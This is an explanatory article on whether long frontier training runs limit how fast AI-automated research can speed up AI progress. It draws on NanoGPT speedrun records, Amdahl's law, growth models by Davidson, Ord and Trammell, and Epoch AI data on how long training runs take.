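# Do large training runs limit how much faster AI research can go?

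## Small experiments, frontier runs and the disagreement about them

Developers make large AI models through training runs, in which a cluster of chips repeatedly adjusts a model's internal numbers until the model does well on a body of data or a set of tasks. They first test most ideas for a better model in small experiments, which are runs that use a small fraction of their computing power. The finished model comes from a frontier run, which is near the largest scale the developer can afford at the time and can occupy a large cluster for three months or more.

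AI systems have taken over much of the work around small experiments. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, cite Anthropic's figure that AI systems wrote over 80% of its approved code by May 2026, up from low single digits in January 2025. Faster coding does not by itself shorten a frontier run, because the chips can do only so many operations a second. It is an open question whether quick small experiments will shorten the whole path from one generation of AI to the next, or whether large runs will stay slow and limit the pace of AI research as a whole.

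### One research cycle

The cycle begins with an idea, perhaps a change to the network's architecture or to the optimiser, the rule for adjusting a model based on its errors. A researcher or an AI agent writes the code and trains a small model with and without the change. Many ideas fail at this point. The developer tests the rest at increasing scale, since a change that helps a small model may do nothing for a large one. The biggest tests are near-frontier experiments, which are large enough relative to the current frontier run to be informative about it. They use so much compute that the developer has to choose carefully which ideas to test this way.

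The developer then settles on a recipe and starts the frontier run. Pretraining, in which the model learns to predict large amounts of data, comes first and usually takes longest. Everything done to the model afterwards is called post-training. Much of it is now reinforcement learning (RL), in which the model attempts tasks and the training program updates it according to how well it did. An RL run can reach frontier scale too. Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Forethought, 2025) described post-training as still far shorter than pretraining, but growing longer and more central to what models can do.

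Once training ends, staff evaluate the model's abilities and risks, and the developer starts using it, often on the company's own research first. The generation time is how long this cycle takes, from one better AI, through the research it improves, to the next better AI. In practice the stages overlap, because researchers can prepare the next frontier run on the remaining chips while the current one occupies the main cluster. A long run therefore doesn't stop research, but it delays the use of a better AI system in that research.

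### The NanoGPT speedrun

The NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a language model to a fixed standard as fast as possible, shows how small an experiment can be. Ecosyste.ms' *NanoGPT (124M) in 3 minutes*, a copy of the project's own description from early 2025, gives the rules. Every run must use eight Nvidia H100 chips and the same stream of training text, taken from a web dataset called FineWeb. The target is a loss of 3.28 on held-out text (loss measures how badly the model predicts, so lower is better). Because results vary by chance from run to run, contestants must submit enough runs to show, at a significance level of 0.01, that the average meets the target. They may change nearly everything else.

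The clock covers only the training, not the warm-up on dummy data or the compilation of the code. In early 2025, compiling the code for the first time took about five minutes, while the record run took three. Researchers therefore wait longer than the recorded time.

The starting point, in May 2024, was a 45-minute replication of the smallest version of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model. By late May 2026 the record was 81.2 seconds, about 33 times faster. *modded nanoGPT WR* (djdumpling, 2026) describes how three students in a Yale course set that record. They tried about two dozen variants of the code. They dropped about a third of the ideas after a single screening run and tested most of the rest in sets of eight runs, enough to tell a real effect from noise. The change that worked was a small adjustable correction to the model's attention layers, which relate each word to earlier ones.

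That correction lowered the loss below the target, so the students could cut the main training schedule from 1,440 steps to 1,410 and still meet the target. The same cut without the correction ran faster still but missed the target, with a loss of 3.283. On the students' development machine, the shorter schedule saved 1.6 seconds, but the correction slowed each step a little and cancelled about 1.1 seconds of that saving.

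AI agents can now run this sort of loop thousands of times. Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026) reports that two coding agents made about 10,000 runs in two weeks on the company's idle chips, at roughly 1.4 chip-hours a run. They competed on a separate track that counts training steps instead of seconds, and cut the best human result by 2%, from 2,990 steps to 2,930. The chips for such small runs still cost money. When METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, set agents to work on the speedrun for a study published in July, the experiments made up around 70 to 90% of the cost of most attempts. METR attributes this partly to its set-up, which gave the agents continuous access to the machines and probably led them to run more experiments than they needed.

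### Utilisation and algorithmic efficiency

Better software can shorten a run of any size in two ways, and it helps to write down what a run's wall-clock time, the calendar time it takes, depends on:

run time = training compute ÷ (number of chips × peak speed of each chip × utilisation)

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations in the run. Utilisation is the share of the chips' peak speed that the run achieves. It falls short of 100% partly because chips have to wait for data from one another. Many frontier models now have layers made up of specialised sub-networks, called experts, spread over many chips. Each of these layers has to send every piece of text to the right experts and collect the results. NVIDIA, which sells the chips, warns that past some point these transfers can't finish while the chips are doing arithmetic, and adding more chips no longer makes the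 run faster.

A hypothetical training run on 100,000 chips, each with a peak of 10^15 operations a second, performs about 3.5 × 10^26 operations in 100 days at 40% utilisation. At 50% utilisation, the same run would take 80 days, and at 100% it would take 40. Raising utilisation on those chips can therefore speed up the run by at most a factor of 2.5.

Algorithmic efficiency is the inverse of the training compute needed to reach a given level of capability, so doubling it halves the number of operations needed for an equally good model. Multiplying training compute by algorithmic efficiency gives effective compute, a rough measure of how good a model the run will produce. A developer who finds a twofold gain for the run above can either halve the compute and get an equally good model, or keep the compute the same and get a better one.

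| What the developer does with a twofold gain | Operations | Run time | Effective compute (old recipe = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trains an equally good model sooner | 1.7 × 10^26 | 50 days | 1 |
| Trains a better model in the same time | 3.5 × 10^26 | 100 days | 2 |
| Splits the gain evenly | 2.4 × 10^26 | 71 days | 1.4 |

Forethought gives a larger example of splitting an efficiency gain between shorter runs and bigger models. Training efficiency rises thirtyfold when runs take two months. The developer cuts run time by a factor of three, to about 20 days, and uses the remaining factor of ten for a bigger model. Eth and Davidson estimate, with substantial uncertainty, that training efficiency doubles about every six months. A developer who put all of that gain into speed could halve its run times twice a year. Eth and Davidson point out that companies have used efficiency gains to make both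 cheaper and more capable models. GPT-3.5 Turbo was mostly a cheaper equivalent of GPT-3.5, while GPT-4 was a more capable successor. They add that developers are generally much more excited by more capable models. A measured rise in efficiency is therefore weak evidence about run times unless we know how developers used it.

Headline speed-ups tend to mix these effects. In a passage that Willison (2026) quotes, the researcher Andrej Karpathy compares OpenAI's original GPT-2 training, which took 168 hours on 32 chips and cost about $43,000, with his own three-hour, $73 run on eight newer ones. The 600-fold saving includes seven years of better hardware. In an April review of the speedrun, METR (2026) cites Parker Whitfill's estimate that the speed-up over the original GPT-2 training is still 707-fold with hardware held constant. In that estimate, algorithmic efficiency accounts for 1.6 to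 1.7 times a year, which compounds to between 27 and 41 times over seven years. The remaining factor, around 20, came from getting more operations per second out of the chips, in part by using a 16-bit number format in which they calculate faster. Such gains are hard to repeat, because a developer can switch to a given number format only once, and a frontier run that already uses it starts much closer to the chips' maximum speed.

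### A run as experiment and a run as production

Developers start frontier runs for two reasons, and both matter to the dispute. A run is production when it applies a recipe the developer already knows will work, so it yields a model but researchers learn little from it that they did not expect. A run is an experiment when it yields information available no other way, such as whether a gain seen in small models holds after a thousandfold increase in compute. Most frontier runs are presumably a mix of the two.

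METR gives a reason to think the experimental part matters. In its July study, it says that developers may not be able to accurately measure how a pretraining method performs on frontier models until they have spent millions of dollars on training compute, though small test runs can serve as proxies. A full frontier run costs far more than a few million dollars, so this applies mainly to near-frontier experiments. METR expects improvements to post-training, or to the way a finished model runs, to be cheaper to check.

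The speedrun has examples on both sides of the disagreement. METR's April review notes that Muon, an optimiser invented by speedrun contestants, was later used to train the large models Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5. The project's organiser also scaled an early version of the speedrun recipe up to a model of 1.5 billion parameters, about twelve times larger, which matched GPT-2's performance on a standard test at 2.5 times lower cost than Karpathy's baseline. But he says in the project description on Ecosyste.ms that some of the methods are unlikely to scale. Small tests can also reject methods that would work in longer runs. Several optimisers failed for the Yale students because they rely on slow-moving averages that need more than 1,500 steps to warm up, and the 81-second run ends before then. djdumpling suspects that some of them might do better on the contest's longer track.

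How a training run can be sped up depends on its purpose. If algorithmic efficiency doubles, a production run reaches the same capability in half the time. But an experimental run to learn how a method behaves at 10^26 operations has to perform all 10^26 operations, however efficient the method is. Only better theory or better extrapolation from small tests could make that run unnecessary. The two kinds of run also delay research differently. Researchers can keep working during a production run, using the AI tools they already have, but anyone whose next decision depends on an experiment must wait for its result.

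### The two views

Eth and Davidson hold what could be called the compounding-loop view, that AI-accelerated research will also shorten or bypass large training runs, so progress can keep accelerating. They study a software intelligence explosion, in which progress accelerates because AI improves AI software on a fixed stock of chips. They treat long training runs as one of two major obstacles to it, the other being the limit that fixed computing power puts on experiments. Forethought describes several ways to overcome the training obstacle. Developers could improve models through shorter fine-tuning, better prompting, or "scaffolding", which is software that lets a model use tools and work in several steps. They might learn to modify parts of existing models instead of training new ones from scratch. If training from scratch remains necessary, efficiency gains can make each run somewhat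 shorter than the one before.

They also regard the length of a run as a choice, in which a developer weighs the value of finishing early against, among other things, the price of computing power. If progress were so fast that a model would be out of date within weeks of its release, finishing early would be worth much more, and developers would shorten their runs. They point out that OpenAI predicted certain properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of its compute, and they think automated researchers might extrapolate well enough to skip many large experiments. They conclude that training time would "likely delay" a software intelligence explosion "rather than prevent it", but they call the question open and allow that every approach without long runs might fail.

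On the bottleneck-shift view, AI can make small experiments very fast, but the large runs then set the pace. If a generation takes six months of research followed by four months of frontier training and evaluation, making research ten times faster cuts the total from ten months to 4.6, and even infinitely fast research cuts it only to four. The one-time speedup is therefore at most 2.5 times, after which more or cleverer AI researchers can help only by changing the large run itself. Competition discourages developers from shortening that run, since a rival that trains for the full four months with the same recipe and chips gets a better model. Proponents of this view can accept that algorithmic efficiency is rising fast, but they expect developers to use the gains to make models more capable rather than to shorten runs.

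The same argument applies to near-frontier experiments in the research phase. If each experiment takes 1% of a frontier run's compute, research chips that could supply one frontier run can supply 100 experiments. If the frontier run grows tenfold and each experiment still takes 1% of it, the same chips can supply only ten, no matter how many AI researchers are waiting to use them. Chan and colleagues think the limited data available suggest that a software-driven explosion is impossible if experiments need proportionally more compute as frontier runs grow. They do not know whether experiments will need it. They write that small experiments may reveal little about ever larger scales, but that researchers can already extrapolate some results from very small ones.

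The pace of progress depends on how much each generation improves on the last, as well as on how long training runs take. Eth and Davidson's statement of the worry assumes both that each generation can build successors only so much more intelligent than itself and that each successor needs lengthy training. If the improvements keep growing, progress can accelerate even with four-month runs, though the runs would still keep it slower than it could otherwise be.

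Chan and colleagues describe at least four frictions that work against an explosion, including diminishing returns to research, limits on compute and data, tasks that are hard to automate, and time-intensive processes, of which long training runs are the main example. They lean towards thinking that an explosion is possible, and Eth and Davidson are among them, so their admission that direct evidence on time-intensive processes is lacking carries some weight. They mention two possible workarounds, repeated post-training of the same model and more efficient training, but leave open how far either can go. AI companies hold much of the data that could settle the matter, and Chan and colleagues want governments to consider requiring companies to report it, including how much training runs and experiments slow their progress.

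## Growth models of training time and acceleration

### Amdahl's law and the research cycle

In 1967 the computer architect Gene Amdahl pointed out that extra processors speed up only the part of a program that can run in parallel. The rest takes as long as before, so it limits the total gain however many processors people add. *The Serial Scaling Hypothesis* (2025), a paper on problems that machines have to solve one step after another, describes this limit as a hard upper bound. The same arithmetic applies to a research cycle in which AI speeds up the research but not the frontier run:

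new cycle time = (research time ÷ research speed-up) + run time

If a 12-month cycle consists of nine months of research and a three-month training run, making research ten times faster cuts the research to 0.9 months and the cycle to 3.9 months, a 3.1-fold speedup. Infinitely fast research would still leave the three-month run, so the speedup can't exceed fourfold. If the cycle instead takes four months, with one month of research and a three-month run, tenfold faster research cuts it to 3.1 months, and infinitely fast research makes it only 1.33 times faster.

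When developers overlap the two steps, new models arrive at intervals as long as the slower step, instead of the sum of both.

| Research and run | Months between models at first | With research 10 times faster | With infinitely fast research | Largest possible gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 months, then 3 months | 12 | 3.9 | 3 | 4 times |
| 1 month, then 3 months | 4 | 3.1 | 3 | 1.33 times |
| 9 months and 3 months, overlapping | 9 | 3 | 3 | 3 times |
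| 1 month and 3 months, overlapping | 3 | 3 | 3 | none |

Overlap gives the developer models more often from the start, but it reduces the gain from faster research. It also doesn't shorten the wait between an idea and a trained model that uses it. Suppose a developer starts a new three-month run as soon as the last one ends. Each new model arrives too late to help with the recipe for the run that is just starting. It can help only with the recipe for the run after that, so the first successor it has helped to design appears six months later.

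Amdahl's law assumes a fixed amount of work. John Gustafson objected in 1988 that people can use faster computers to solve larger problems in the same time. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) presents both arguments in its account of AI-assisted work. AI developers can similarly fit more research between training runs. If research were ten times faster and there were a run every three months, each training recipe could draw on 30 months' worth of research at the old pace. Training runs would still limit how often new generations appear, but each generation could improve much more on the last.

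### The condition for acceleration

How much bigger is a question for growth models. Most of them adapt an equation that the economist Charles Jones proposed in 1995 to describe technological progress. Chan and colleagues use this form, which leaves out limits on compute and data:

rate of change of A = A^(1−β) × E^λ

A is the quality of AI software and E is the effective amount of research labour. β measures how much harder new ideas become to find as software improves, and λ measures how strongly progress responds to extra researchers. Once AI does all the research, better software lets a developer run more AI researchers, or more capable ones, on the same chips. E then rises in proportion to A. Substituting A for E and dividing by A gives the percentage growth rate of software, up to a constant:

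growth rate = A^(λ−β)

Each improvement in software raises the growth rate if λ is larger than β and lowers it if λ is smaller. Economists usually express this through the ratio r = λ/β, the returns to research effort, so progress accelerates when r > 1. An r of 2 means that software doubles twice each time the total research effort so far doubles.

The best historical estimates that Chan and colleagues cite, by Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill, put r between 1.2 and 1.9 in three subfields of AI research. These estimates are very uncertain, and their 90% credible intervals, which should contain the true value with 90% probability, extend below 1 in two of the subfields and begin at 1.07 in the third. Using averages of 1.40 for λ and 1.01 for β, Chan and colleagues calculate that each doubling of software would take 76% as long as the one before. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, progress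 would be ten times faster after about 17 months, provided that nothing else slows it down.

A λ of 1.40 is surprisingly high, because it means doubling the number of researchers more than doubles the pace. Toby Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, states Jones's theory with λ no higher than 1, since researchers working at the same time duplicate some of each other's work. With the same r and a lower λ, progress would still accelerate, but more slowly. Chan and colleagues also warn that the estimates come from years when compute grew quickly, so some of the gains attributed to software may have come from more chips.

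Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), by Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden, estimates a median r of 1.2, with a range from 0.4 to 3.6. They start from an estimate of 1.4 for image-recognition software and raise it to 4 to include capability gains and post-training. They then lower it to 1.2 because the supply of chips would no longer grow and good ideas would be running out. These adjustments rely heavily on judgement, and each of the larger ones is enough by itself to move r across 1. Davidson and Houlden put the probability of acceleration at about 60%.

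*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) splits r in two. One part measures how fast research effort increases the amount of AI labour that a fixed stock of chips can supply. The other measures how fast that effort loosens the limit that human-only tasks place on research. Both must exceed 1 for a software intelligence explosion. Tadepalli estimates the first at 1.07 (95% interval 0.45 to 2.52) and the second at 3.45 (0.60 to 8.22). An explosion occurs in 49% of simulations that sample the uncertain inputs.

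None of these estimates of r measures how long training takes. In Jones's equation, an improvement in A raises E immediately, as if developers could put every new idea into a working AI researcher as soon as they found it. Tadepalli points out that his model doesn't cover the conditions under which limits on training compute or experiments would prevent an explosion. An r above 1 therefore shows that research could accelerate if training were instantaneous, but it doesn't settle whether large training runs would limit that acceleration.

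### Davidson's reply to the retraining objection

Davidson addresses this omission in Forethought's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), which he describes as a rough research note. He accepts that developers may have to train each new generation of models from scratch. But Amdahl's law caps the gain only if training runs stay the same length, and he argues that developers can shorten them with the same software progress that improves their models.

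He measures acceleration by how many times software has to double before the pace of software progress doubles. His rough median is five, though he thinks it could be as low as two or higher than ten. With retraining, the developer also has to halve the length of the training run for the whole cycle to take half as long. Doubling training efficiency does this if the developer uses the whole gain to shorten the run. At his median estimate, the pace therefore doubles after six software doublings instead of five, because one extra doubling is needed to shorten training.

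The extra doubling lengthens the process by a larger percentage when progress would otherwise have accelerated faster. If the pace doubles every five software doublings, each doubling takes 87% as long as the last, and all of them together take 7.7 times as long as the first. If retraining raises the number from five to six, each doubling takes 89% as long as the last and the total is 9.2 times the first, so the whole process takes about 19% longer. This agrees with Davidson's estimate of roughly 20%. In his most aggressive scenario, the pace doubles with every software doubling, and retraining raises the number from one to two. The total then rises from 2 to 3.4 times the length of the first doubling, an increase of 71%.

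The figure of five doublings already assumes that progress accelerates. In Davidson and Houlden's model, it corresponds roughly to an r of 2.5, well above their overall median of 1.2. At 1.2, the pace would double only once in every 20 software doublings. Raising that to 21 would hardly matter, but there would be little acceleration to delay. Chan and colleagues' figures imply faster acceleration, with the pace doubling after about 2.6 software doublings. Davidson's rule raises this to 3.6 and lengthens the time to a tenfold pace from 17 months to about 23.

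The rule also rests on several premises, most of which Davidson states. One is that research and training happen one after the other, though he notes that in reality they overlap. Ignoring the overlap overstates how much retraining slows progress at first. If research takes nine months and the run takes three, the developer can do both at once and doesn't need to shorten the run until research is three times faster. After that, the run has to shrink in step with research, as the rule requires.

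A second premise is that developers can spread training over enough chips. Training consists of many updates to the model, each starting from the result of the last. If a new method needs half as many updates, the run takes half the time. If it instead halves the arithmetic in each update, the run takes half the time only if the cluster can finish each update twice as fast, which becomes harder as each chip has less to do. Davidson accepts that retraining could slow an explosion much more if training doesn't parallelise well enough. Under his rule, a three-month run has to finish in nine days at ten times the present pace, and in less than a day at a hundred times.

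Davidson also wrote that developers released frontier models one to two years apart, while runs took about three months. A three-month run takes up an eighth to a quarter of that cycle, so a developer could double the pace of releases through faster research alone. If a generation takes only four months, the run takes up three-quarters of it, and the developer can't double the pace without shortening the run. The length of a generation depends partly on whether a release that builds on an existing pretrained model counts as a new one.

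Lastly, developers have to choose shorter runs over better models. In Davidson's median case, they spend only one software doubling in six on shortening runs, but competition may discourage even that. Developers showed little sign of shortening runs when he wrote. Chan and colleagues cite a July 2025 analysis by Luke Emberson and Yafah Edelman, *Frontier training runs will likely stop getting longer by around 2027*, whose title implies that runs were still lengthening.

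### The spreadsheet model

Davidson also built a spreadsheet model, which gives much longer delays. It begins when a developer finishes training an AI that can do all AI research, in a run that took 100 days and 10^29 operations. The developer then splits the same computing power equally between research on better algorithms and continual retraining. For comparison, Davidson made a second version in which all the computing power goes to research and every improvement takes effect immediately. He thinks this version suits improvements that come from better prompting, better tool use and perhaps fine-tuning.

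In both versions, software progress starts about ten times faster than it was in early 2025, with algorithms becoming twice as efficient roughly every month. Retraining gains little at first because the early improvements have to outweigh 100 days of earlier training. By day 60, each new operation is worth four of the original ones, yet effective training compute has risen only from 1 × 10^29 to 1.6 × 10^29. It reaches 2.5 × 10^29 on day 100 and 1.3 × 10^30 on day 200, a 13-fold gain. The accompanying text gives a 100-fold gain by day 200, but Davidson's table doesn't support that.

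The AI researchers' productivity rises in proportion to effective training compute, so progress eventually speeds up and, in the equations, becomes infinite after a finite time. Davidson uses the date when this happens to mark the end of the explosion, but expects real AI to reach some other limit sooner. The table gives the number of months until progress becomes infinite in the equations.

| Software doublings before the pace of research doubles | Without retraining | With retraining, first run 100 days | With retraining, first run 30 days |
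|---|---|---|---|
| 4.3 | 8 | 27 | 16 |
| 3 | 5 | 16 | 10 |
| 2 | 3 | 10 | (no figure) |
| 1.5 | 1.3 | 4.6 | 3.2 |

In Davidson's model, an intelligence explosion takes 3 to 3.5 times as long if the first training run lasts 100 days, and 2 to 2.5 times as long if it lasts 30 days. Davidson concludes that an explosion within ten months is unlikely unless training runs have become shorter before it starts, or developers make large gains without retraining.

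The spreadsheet's result differs from the 20% estimate because it starts from a different situation. In the theoretical analysis, developers gradually shorten their runs as research speeds up. By the time software progress is ten times faster, a 100-day run has shrunk to about ten days and causes little further delay. The spreadsheet starts with research already ten times faster, but with a run that still takes 100 days. Davidson therefore considers the spreadsheet more useful if automation arrives suddenly and the theoretical analysis more useful if it arrives gradually.

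Events since then don't clearly match either case. According to Anthropic figures reported by Chan and colleagues, the share of the company's research work that AI did largely on its own, with only high-level human oversight, rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% by August. In September, Chan and colleagues still put the length of a training run at three months or more. If research is speeding up while runs stay this long, developers are approaching something like the spreadsheet's starting point. But a larger share of automated work doesn't mean that software progress is ten times faster, and developers may still shorten their runs.

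Even the version with retraining leniently assumes that the developer keeps adding training to a running total and that the AI researchers improve continuously as the total rises. A developer who starts a new model from scratch has to wait until the run is complete to get better AI researchers. Davidson mentions that the economist Ege Erdil made a version in which developers have to train new models from scratch.

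Davidson and Houlden returned to the question in August 2025 with a larger model. They simulate an explosion many times with different parameter values, and account for retraining with the same rule of one extra software doubling. Retraining makes almost no difference to the results. The probability of fitting at least three years of AI progress into one year is 57% with retraining and 56% without it. For at least ten years of progress, the probability is 19% with retraining and 17% without it.

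Retraining appears slightly helpful in these figures, partly because the rule works in both directions. When progress is slowing, developers can let runs grow longer and get better models, which makes the slowdown gentler. But this test can't show that long runs are harmless. Davidson and Houlden say they already allowed for training time in their estimate of the initial speed-up from full automation, a factor between 2 and 32 with a median of 8. The length of the first run made a large difference in the spreadsheet, but the simulation has no separate setting for it.

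### Generation time and vertical asymptotes

In Davidson's analysis, training runs can keep shrinking for as long as progress accelerates. Ord, a philosopher at the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, examines what happens if they can't keep shrinking. His paper is mainly about whether growth can have a vertical asymptote, a date by which the modeled quantity passes every finite level. The simplest example is an AI capability A that grows at a rate of A². If A starts at 1 when t = 0, it follows the curve A = 1/(1−t), which goes to infinity at t = 1.

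That equation treats the feedback as continuous, but AI systems improve in rounds, and each round takes time. Ord writes A_n for capability after n rounds and T_n for the generation time of the nth round. If f(A) is the improvement that an AI of capability A can produce in its successor, then

A_(n+1) = A_n + f(A_n)

time after n rounds = T_1 + T_2 + … + T_n

Each round adds a finite amount, so A is finite after any finite number of rounds. It can grow past every level by a given date only if infinitely many rounds fit before that date. If every round takes at least a month, at most twelve fit into a year, so there is no asymptote, however large the improvements become. With f(A) = A², the example in which A reached infinity in continuous time, A goes from 1 to 2, 6, 42, 1,806 and then 3,263,442 in five rounds.

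Infinitely many rounds can fit into a finite time only if the generation times shrink fast enough to add up to a finite total. Ord calls this the Zeno condition, after Zeno's paradox about covering a distance in ever smaller steps. If the first round takes three months and each later one takes half as long as the one before, the total is six months. If every round is 10% shorter than the last, the total is 30 months. But if the second round takes a half of three months, the third a third, the fourth a quarter, and so on, the total grows without limit, even though the generation time approaches zero.

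The other condition is that A grows without bound, which even slow growth can satisfy. For example, A could increase by 1 each round, or by a half, then a third, then a quarter, and so on. Ord proves that growth has a vertical asymptote if and only if it meets both conditions, so even enormous improvements in each generation can't substitute for shorter generations.

Davidson's rule meets the Zeno condition because it halves the cycle every time the pace doubles. He and Ord therefore agree on the mathematics but differ over how short the cycle can get. Ord expects the time needed to train a new generation to reach a floor, though he doesn't estimate where. He also doubts that anyone in the field expects capability to become infinite. An asymptote in a model is a sign that something the model leaves out will limit growth first, and that limit could be the length of a training run.

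### Faster-than-exponential growth with long runs

Growth can be faster than exponential without reaching a vertical asymptote. Exponential growth has a constant percentage rate, and growth is faster than exponential if that rate keeps rising. In economists' usual equation, A grows at a rate proportional to A^r, which gives a vertical asymptote whenever r is above 1, so anyone who relies on it will treat faster-than-exponential growth and growth with an asymptote as the same thing. Ord shows that they differ when each round of improvement takes a fixed time. For example, an AI whose monthly growth rate rises by ten percentage points every month, from 10% to 20% to 30% and so on, improves faster than exponentially but never reaches an asymptote.

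Chan and colleagues' estimates of λ and β can illustrate how much runs of a fixed length might matter. Suppose a developer starts a three-month frontier run every three months, using the best recipe available at the time. The newest finished model does the research, which at first doubles software quality every 4.5 months. With these values, the pace of research is 1.2 times its starting value after six months, 1.8 times after a year, 3.2 times after 18 months, 8.5 times after two years and 20 times after 27 months. Without any delay for training, it reaches ten times its starting value after about 17 months, so on these assumptions three-month runs postpone the tenfold acceleration by seven to ten months.

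This calculation favours the compounding-loop view by assuming that AI researchers can keep improving the recipe at full speed during a run, without knowing how the run turns out. That is reasonable if the frontier run only serves to produce a model. But if researchers also need its result to choose between ideas, much of the extra research has to wait. The later figures are also hard to believe, because software would improve more than 10,000-fold in the three months after month 27. That is far outside anything economists have measured. Chan and colleagues note that researchers have checked such equations against growth rates of a few percent a year.

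If generation time reaches a floor, long-run growth is linear if each generation adds a fixed amount of improvement and exponential if it adds a fixed percentage. Ord finds exponential growth quite plausible. Its speed depends heavily on where the floor is. If an AI's capability doubles with each generation, it grows 2-fold in a year with 12-month generations, 16-fold with three-month generations, and about 4,000-fold with one-month generations.

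Ord sketches how an explosion might then unfold. At first, human researchers drive exponential growth. As AI takes over their work, the generation time falls and growth becomes faster than exponential. Once the generation time stops falling, growth is exponential again, but at a much higher rate, until AI approaches some limit and levels off. In this sequence, the compounding-loop view could be right about the second phase and the bottleneck-shift view about the third.

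Some ways of improving AI don't need a frontier training run. Ord lists feedback loops that take from seconds, such as redesigning an AI's scaffolding, to decades, such as inventing a successor to today's chip-making technology. He doubts that the quick loops can replace long runs, because each improves only a small part of what makes an AI good at research, and he expects its gains to run out if the rest stays the same. An AI that repeatedly rewrites its own scaffolding may improve for a while, but he thinks it very unlikely to keep improving without a change to the underlying model. He gives no measurements for this, and it is where he differs most from Davidson, who says large gains from post-training could allow a very fast explosion without retraining.

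Ord argues that measuring r over a limited period can't confirm or rule out an asymptote, because an asymptote depends on what happens at levels of capability nobody has reached. A value above 1 is some evidence for an explosion, but he also wants to know how quickly generation times are falling and how far they can fall. He suggests that governments could require frontier developers to report generation times, especially for pretraining and RL. He adds that even a constant tenfold speed-up would bring a decade of progress every year.

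### Trammell's limit on parallel research

Jones's equation has another weakness that affects training runs. It puts no limit on how fast progress can be at any moment, given enough researchers. Phil Trammell, who heads economics at the research organisation Epoch AI, disputes this in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (2026). He gives the example of trying to raise a robot factory's productivity. No number of today's engineers could double it in ten minutes, because they would have to find, install and test improvements, probably several times over.

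The parameter λ already allows each extra researcher to add less than the last. But if λ is 0.5, a hundred times as many researchers still make progress ten times faster, and a million times as many make it a thousand times faster. Trammell instead proposes a ceiling, set by the "parallelisation technology" available at the time. This is his term for whatever lets people divide research into separate tasks, carry them out at once and combine the results. In his model, effective research effort depends on whichever is scarcer, the researchers or the means of using them together. His example of a technology that raises the ceiling is Anthropic's agent teams, which coordinate many AI agents on one project.

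With a ceiling of this kind, research on a fixed stock of chips still doesn't explode in Trammell's model if r is below 1. But if r is above 1, the outcome depends on how quickly the ceiling rises as technology improves.

| How quickly parallelisation technology improves | What happens after AI automates research |
|---|---|
| At least as fast as the supply of AI researchers | An explosion, as in the usual models |
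| More slowly than the supply of researchers, but faster than technology overall | A slower explosion |
| Only fast enough to sustain exponential growth | Perhaps a higher growth rate, but one that doesn't keep rising |

So r > 1 is still necessary for a software intelligence explosion, but no longer sufficient. Trammell thinks a shortage of researchers usually mattered more than the ceiling in the past. Historical data could therefore be consistent with r above 1 but be a poor guide to what happens when the number of AI researchers grows a thousandfold.

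Trammell identifies two reasons why AI research isn't perfectly parallel. One is that AI researchers have to coordinate, learning from each other's results and avoiding duplicate work. This should be easier for them than for people, because they can share code and experiment logs without years of training. He expects a large one-time gain from the switch to AI researchers, followed by a limit at some higher level.

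The other reason is what Trammell calls the serial depth of experiments. In a training run, many computations have to wait for earlier ones. More chips let a developer run more experiments side by side, but in his account only technological advances, such as faster chips, can make each experiment shorter. If a training run takes three months, a second cluster lets the developer train two models in that time, but it doesn't necessarily let the developer train one model in six weeks. As in Amdahl's law, the serial part limits the speedup, but here that part can shrink as technology improves. Davidson and Ord disagree about whether it will shrink fast enough.

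Trammell doesn't claim that these limits will prevent or even delay an explosion. AI could also speed up research without adding more researchers, for example through better judgement about which experiments to run. With good enough judgement, researchers would need to run fewer experiments in sequence. But any frontier training run they still needed would take just as long.

According to Trammell, the models that economists and AI forecasters have used so far contain no parallelisation technology. These forecasters include the AI Futures Project, whose AI Futures Model he mentions for its treatment of research judgement. Tadepalli places the group's work, like Davidson and Houlden's, in a tradition based on Jones's equation. That equation has no delay for training, but a forecaster can add one separately, as Davidson did, so we can't tell from this tradition alone whether the AI Futures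 Model includes training time.

Nobody has measured how fast the ceiling on parallel research rises. Trammell proposes giving larger and larger groups of AI agents the same well-defined problem, such as speeding up NanoGPT training, and comparing how far each group gets in a fixed time. Researchers could then see at what point extra agents mostly repeat each other's work, and whether better coordination tools move that point. Prime Intellect's two agents made thousands of runs on the NanoGPT speedrun, but two agents are too few to show where adding more would stop helping. NanoGPT runs are also so short that researchers would learn more from such a test about coordination than about the serial depth of a three-month run.

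## Records of real runs and releases

Frontier training runs got longer from 2020 to at least mid-2025, although Davidson expects developers to shorten them as research speeds up. Yet by 2026 new models were appearing so often that the most capable one typically lost its lead within two months. Developers could train for longer and still release models this often because they can overlap their runs and improve a model without pretraining a new one.

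### How long frontier runs take

Chan and colleagues take their figure of three months or more from Emberson and Edelman's July 2025 analysis for Epoch AI. Emberson and Edelman looked at language models released after 2020 that were among the five largest by training compute at the time, and had estimates of training time for 38 of them. They fitted a straight line to the logarithm of training time against publication date and found that training time grew by a factor of about 1.4 each year (90% confidence interval 1.3 to 1.5). At that rate, runs double in length roughly every two years.

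Outsiders now have less information about training runs. A 2026 table from Epoch AI has a speculative figure for GPT-5's training compute, but none for the next five main models in that series, GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.5.

Emberson and Edelman attribute about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018 to longer runs. The share in recent years is probably smaller. Epoch AI estimates, in an article on how long it takes to build up computing power, that frontier training compute grows fivefold a year. The 1.4-fold annual growth in run length accounts for only about a fifth of that on a logarithmic scale. If runs stopped getting longer and nothing else changed, compute growth would fall to about 3.6-fold a year. Emberson and Edelman note that developers could make up the difference by using more chips, either by building clusters faster or by spreading a run over several clusters.

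They expect training runs to stop getting longer at about nine months, because a longer run would no longer make economic sense. Their central estimate for when this will happen is May 2027, with a 90% interval from August 2025 to September 2029. The trend line implies that a frontier run took between four and five months when they published, and will take nearly seven months by September 2026.

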